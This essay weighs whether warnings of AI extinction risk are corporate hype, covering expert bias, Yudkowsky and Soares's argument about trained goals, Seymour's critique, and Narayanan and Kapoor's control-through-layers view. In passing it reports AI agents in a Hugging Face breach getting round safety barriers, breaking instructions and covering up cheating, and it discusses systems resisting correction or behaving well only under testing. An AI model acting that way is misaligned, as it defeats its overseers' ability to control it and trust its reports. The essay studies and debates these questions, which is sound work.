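Price's principle supports investigating a danger more convincingly than it supports any particular remedy. A false alarm in an emergency room takes up a few hours and a bed. The burden of AI safety research is similarly small compared with the harm of extinction, but a worldwide halt could delay medical treatments for decades, and governments might have to use force to maintain it. Someone who accepts the principle could still support the research and oppose the halt.

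### Experts from the same culture

Hype critics' best response is to question the probabilities themselves. Price's answer to Pascal's mugging works only if the experts' estimates are meaningful. If those estimates come from the same culture that produces the hype, they already reflect an inflated idea of AI's power.

Philip Ball makes a version of this argument in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect. He says the real counter-argument is about framing, not numbers. He argues that Silicon Valley spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men whose technology no one else can understand, so successfully that the men now seem to believe it. He quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". People inside the industry get a respectful hearing whether they promise abundance or predict doom, while journalists pigeonhole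 outside critics as sceptics.

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* accepts that many well-qualified people sincerely expect a catastrophe, but argues that their view became the industry standard partly because it suited the companies. This is a much better argument than accusing them of lying. If companies hire, fund and publicise people who already think AI is enormously powerful, the group's opinion will be biased even if every member is honest.

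With the invented numbers, the listener puts the probability of danger at 13% after hearing the warning from the executive with a marketing incentive. An academic then gives the same warning. If she is independent and would warn only 20% of the time when there is no danger, the probability rises to 37%. If her field's culture makes false warnings as common among academics as among executives, it rises to 17%. If she is repeating what she heard from the executive, it stays at 13%. So Alexander's argument that unaffiliated experts are just as worried as company staff is good evidence against a corporate plot, but how strongly it supports the danger being real depends on how those experts came to be worried.

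Shared culture explains some experts' concern better than others'. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he became alarmed in 2023, so immersion in the field can't be the whole explanation. Critics may prefer the superforecasters' estimate of less than 0.5%, since it came mostly from people outside the field. But even a risk of one in 10,000 would be a thousand times greater than the accident rate that Price took from aviation, though it is at least fifty times lower than AI experts' median estimate and well below what most worried researchers think.

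Critics can reply that nobody should do arithmetic with such figures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. This is a fair objection to a politician who treats "10%" as a measurement, but it doesn't support confidence that the risk is negligible, since that would also require an estimate.

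Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* proposes examining the pathways to a disaster and the assumptions behind the numbers. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment, and say they have no special expertise in AI. Their position is close to Bengio's. He wrote in a Q&A about catastrophic risk that judging it takes knowledge of several fields, not just AI. If he is right, Bender has good grounds to object when journalists ask only people who build the systems.

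### An argument that doesn't rely on the companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares set out such a pathway in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody knows in detail what goals the resulting system has. They point out that evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception once they were clever enough. A much more capable AI might likewise pursue goals that were associated with high scores in training but that its makers never wanted.

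It is hard to accuse them of hype, largely because of what they ask for. They want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which would leave the companies without the product that investors are paying for. They also think the companies' plans for controlling such a system are hopelessly inadequate. A reader who distrusts everything Altman and Amodei say therefore still has to deal with the book's reasoning.

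The Contrarian objects that Yudkowsky has been very useful to the people he opposes. Yudkowsky's institute has received millions from Silicon Valley donors, and Altman's Twitter biography once read "eliezer yudkowsky fan fiction account". In 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with doing more than anyone else to speed up AGI. If Altman is even partly right, Yudkowsky's warnings have had some of the effect that critics of AI hype complain about. That would be painful for him, but it doesn't identify a mistake in his argument about training.

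But the argument has weak points too. Engineers check a system's results and correct them along the way, and no one did this for evolution, so the analogy may exaggerate how far a trained system will drift from what its makers want. Yudkowsky and Soares are also far more confident than most worried researchers, and readers can take their reasoning as grounds for caution without accepting the certainty of their title.

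### Seymour on goals

The British socialist writer Richard Seymour disputes the goals step directly in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger are sincere but thinks they have made a philosophical mistake.

Seymour writes that a large language model is a fixed function that runs each time somebody uses it. It has "no interiority, no subjectivity, no active persistence over time". When researchers say that a model has a goal, they are at best taking what philosophers call the intentional stance, describing a thing as if it had beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour well. People do this when they say a thermostat wants the room to be warmer. Seymour accepts that this can be useful, but says that an ascribed goal is only a regularity in the machine's output and not a real cause. He accuses Bostrom and others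 of forgetting this halfway through their argument. They begin with goals as a manner of speaking, he says, and then treat those goals as if they could cause new ones, such as self-preservation and gathering resources.

Seymour is right that people easily slip from one sense of "goal" to the other, and that talk of AI systems "deciding" to rebel encourages this. But the safety argument doesn't require inner goals. A chess program has no inner life, yet if it is programmed only to win, it will protect its queen, because its search shows that losing the queen usually means losing the game. "Protect the queen" is an ascribed goal that follows from another ascribed goal, winning. The program doesn't really want to keep its queen, but something in it, whatever we call it, causes its moves, and its opponent will probably still lose.

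In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio gives a similar answer to people who say that AI merely predicts the next word or will never be conscious. He thinks such statements conflate several ideas. The danger depends on what a system can do and what it is directed towards, not on whether it is conscious, and developers already build systems that pursue goals in this sense. Nobody knows whether very capable AI requires consciousness. The same reply applies to the writer Tyler Austin Harper's claim, quoted in Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". Harper may be right about understanding, but a system that can find flaws in a bank's software has that ability whether or not it understands banking.

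Seymour also applies his argument to the Hugging Face breach. In Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he says that OpenAI had connected its models to tools that let them act in the digital world and had relaxed safety restrictions to test them, so the programs did what OpenAI had set them up to do. He is right that people made the decisions that led to the breach. But OpenAI hadn't set the agents up to attack Hugging Face, and the goals step is about that gap between what developers want and what a system does.

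*p(Doom) Is Stupid* is useful here because it shares much of Seymour's scepticism. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and gives little credence to claims that AI is close to consciousness. But it notes that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, and it concludes that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* gives a more technical version of Seymour's argument, drawing on an AI practitioner known as Sam. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually settles on a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next. Sam thinks such a policy might count as internal motivation, and that the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips makes sense for a system of this kind. But these systems learn well only in small worlds such as Go or simple video games,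 because a bigger world takes far more data and time. Language models learned to cope with the wider world by predicting text instead. On this account, people fear a combination of the two kinds of system that doesn't exist.

However, companies have since begun to build the combination. They take a language model that has learned a great deal from text and use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks such as writing working programs. Sam's point about scale may still apply to tasks where nobody can quickly check the result, such as running a company for a year. But it no longer supports a clear division between systems that have something like motivation and systems that know about the world.

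Seymour's argument has another consequence, which he may not intend. If an ascribed goal only summarises behaviour under the conditions researchers have tested, it is a poor guide to behaviour under new conditions. This counts equally against anyone who claims to know that a future system will seek power and against a company that says a system that was helpful in every test will stay helpful once it has much more power.

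### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* offers the most developed argument that AI will remain controllable. They use "normal" to mean that people will adopt AI gradually, through existing institutions, and can stay in charge of it throughout. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is trivial. Their argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so it avoids the genetic fallacy.

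The first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI methods can improve very fast while their effects on the economy arrive slowly. They separate the invention of new methods from the development of products that use them, and both from diffusion, which is how those products spread through the economy. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had also redesigned the building and the work. Diffusion is even slower in fields where mistakes can kill people. One widely used program for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's figures but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about adopting new tools, which gives people more time to adapt.

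The second half is about control. Many safety advocates look for a way to give a system the right goals, because they doubt that anyone could restrain a superintelligence with the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the layers of protection that engineers use elsewhere: narrow permissions, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and human approval for important actions. They also doubt that anyone would hand great power to the paperclip-making AI, because a system that misunderstood its instructions so badly would fail at small jobs long before it got a large one. They accept that a system might behave well under testing and badly later, but treat this as an engineering problem. They therefore recommend making society more resilient, and oppose drastic restrictions that would concentrate AI in a few hands.

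If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the control step fails in most realistic cases. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Attackers don't need a hospital's permission to use AI, so slow diffusion should protect people less well against misuse. Yet VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited flaws discovered with AI no more often than other flaws, which suggests that attackers are also slow to change. The breach at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with their account, because it happened before any hospital or factory had to decide whether to adopt anything, and the agents got round the kind of barrier that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. OpenAI later contained the agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

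AI companies also adopt AI faster than the rest of the economy, as Anthropic's rapid switch to code written by Claude shows. If loss of control begins inside a company that uses its own models to build their successors, slow adoption elsewhere won't help much.

Bengio tells people who think AGI is decades away that laws and treaties also take many years, so a distant danger can still be a reason to start now. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable could therefore weaken the case for emergency measures without weakening the case for building institutions. In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until much stronger systems existed, and that a strong form of AGI would not be one if it came soon. Much of their remaining disagreement is about how soon such systems will arrive and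 how quickly people will rely on them.

### Four consistent views

Whether companies exaggerate and whether advanced AI is dangerous are separate questions, and some people hold each of the four possible combinations of answers.

The science writer Leigh Phillips thinks the hype and the risk are both real. He replied to critics like Seymour a day later, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Phillips grants that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom did not come true. But he points out that there was a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf. He thinks false alarms are a reason to demand better evidence, and he wants trade unions and governments to confront the danger together.

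Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu probably come closest to answering no to both. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they take claims about AI's future powers literally. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reject their critics' claim that Mechanize's "work will destroy the world."

| | Advanced AI is seriously dangerous | Advanced AI is not an extinction threat |
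|---|---|---|
| **The companies' claims are hype** | Phillips | Seymour |
| **The companies' claims are not hype** | Alexander | Barnett and colleagues |

The table simplifies some of these views. Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, denies that the companies' warnings are a marketing plot, but that doesn't commit him to believing their advertisements. Seymour denies that a malevolent superintelligence is coming but worries that people will exploit badly protected AI systems for fraud, sabotage and attacks on infrastructure, so he is more sceptical about loss of control than about misuse. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, similarly expects no extinction but thinks that companies pursuing superintelligence will do other, avoidable damage.

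Each view is consistent, but each depends on claims that evidence could overturn. Phillips and Alexander would have less reason to worry if AI systems became much more capable over several years and still accepted correction, even when breaking the rules would earn them a higher score. Seymour and Barnett would have more reason to worry if systems kept resisting correction in ways that better engineering didn't fix. Barnett and his co-authors complain that stories of doom are unfalsifiable, and their complaint would be stronger if they said in advance which results would change their own minds.
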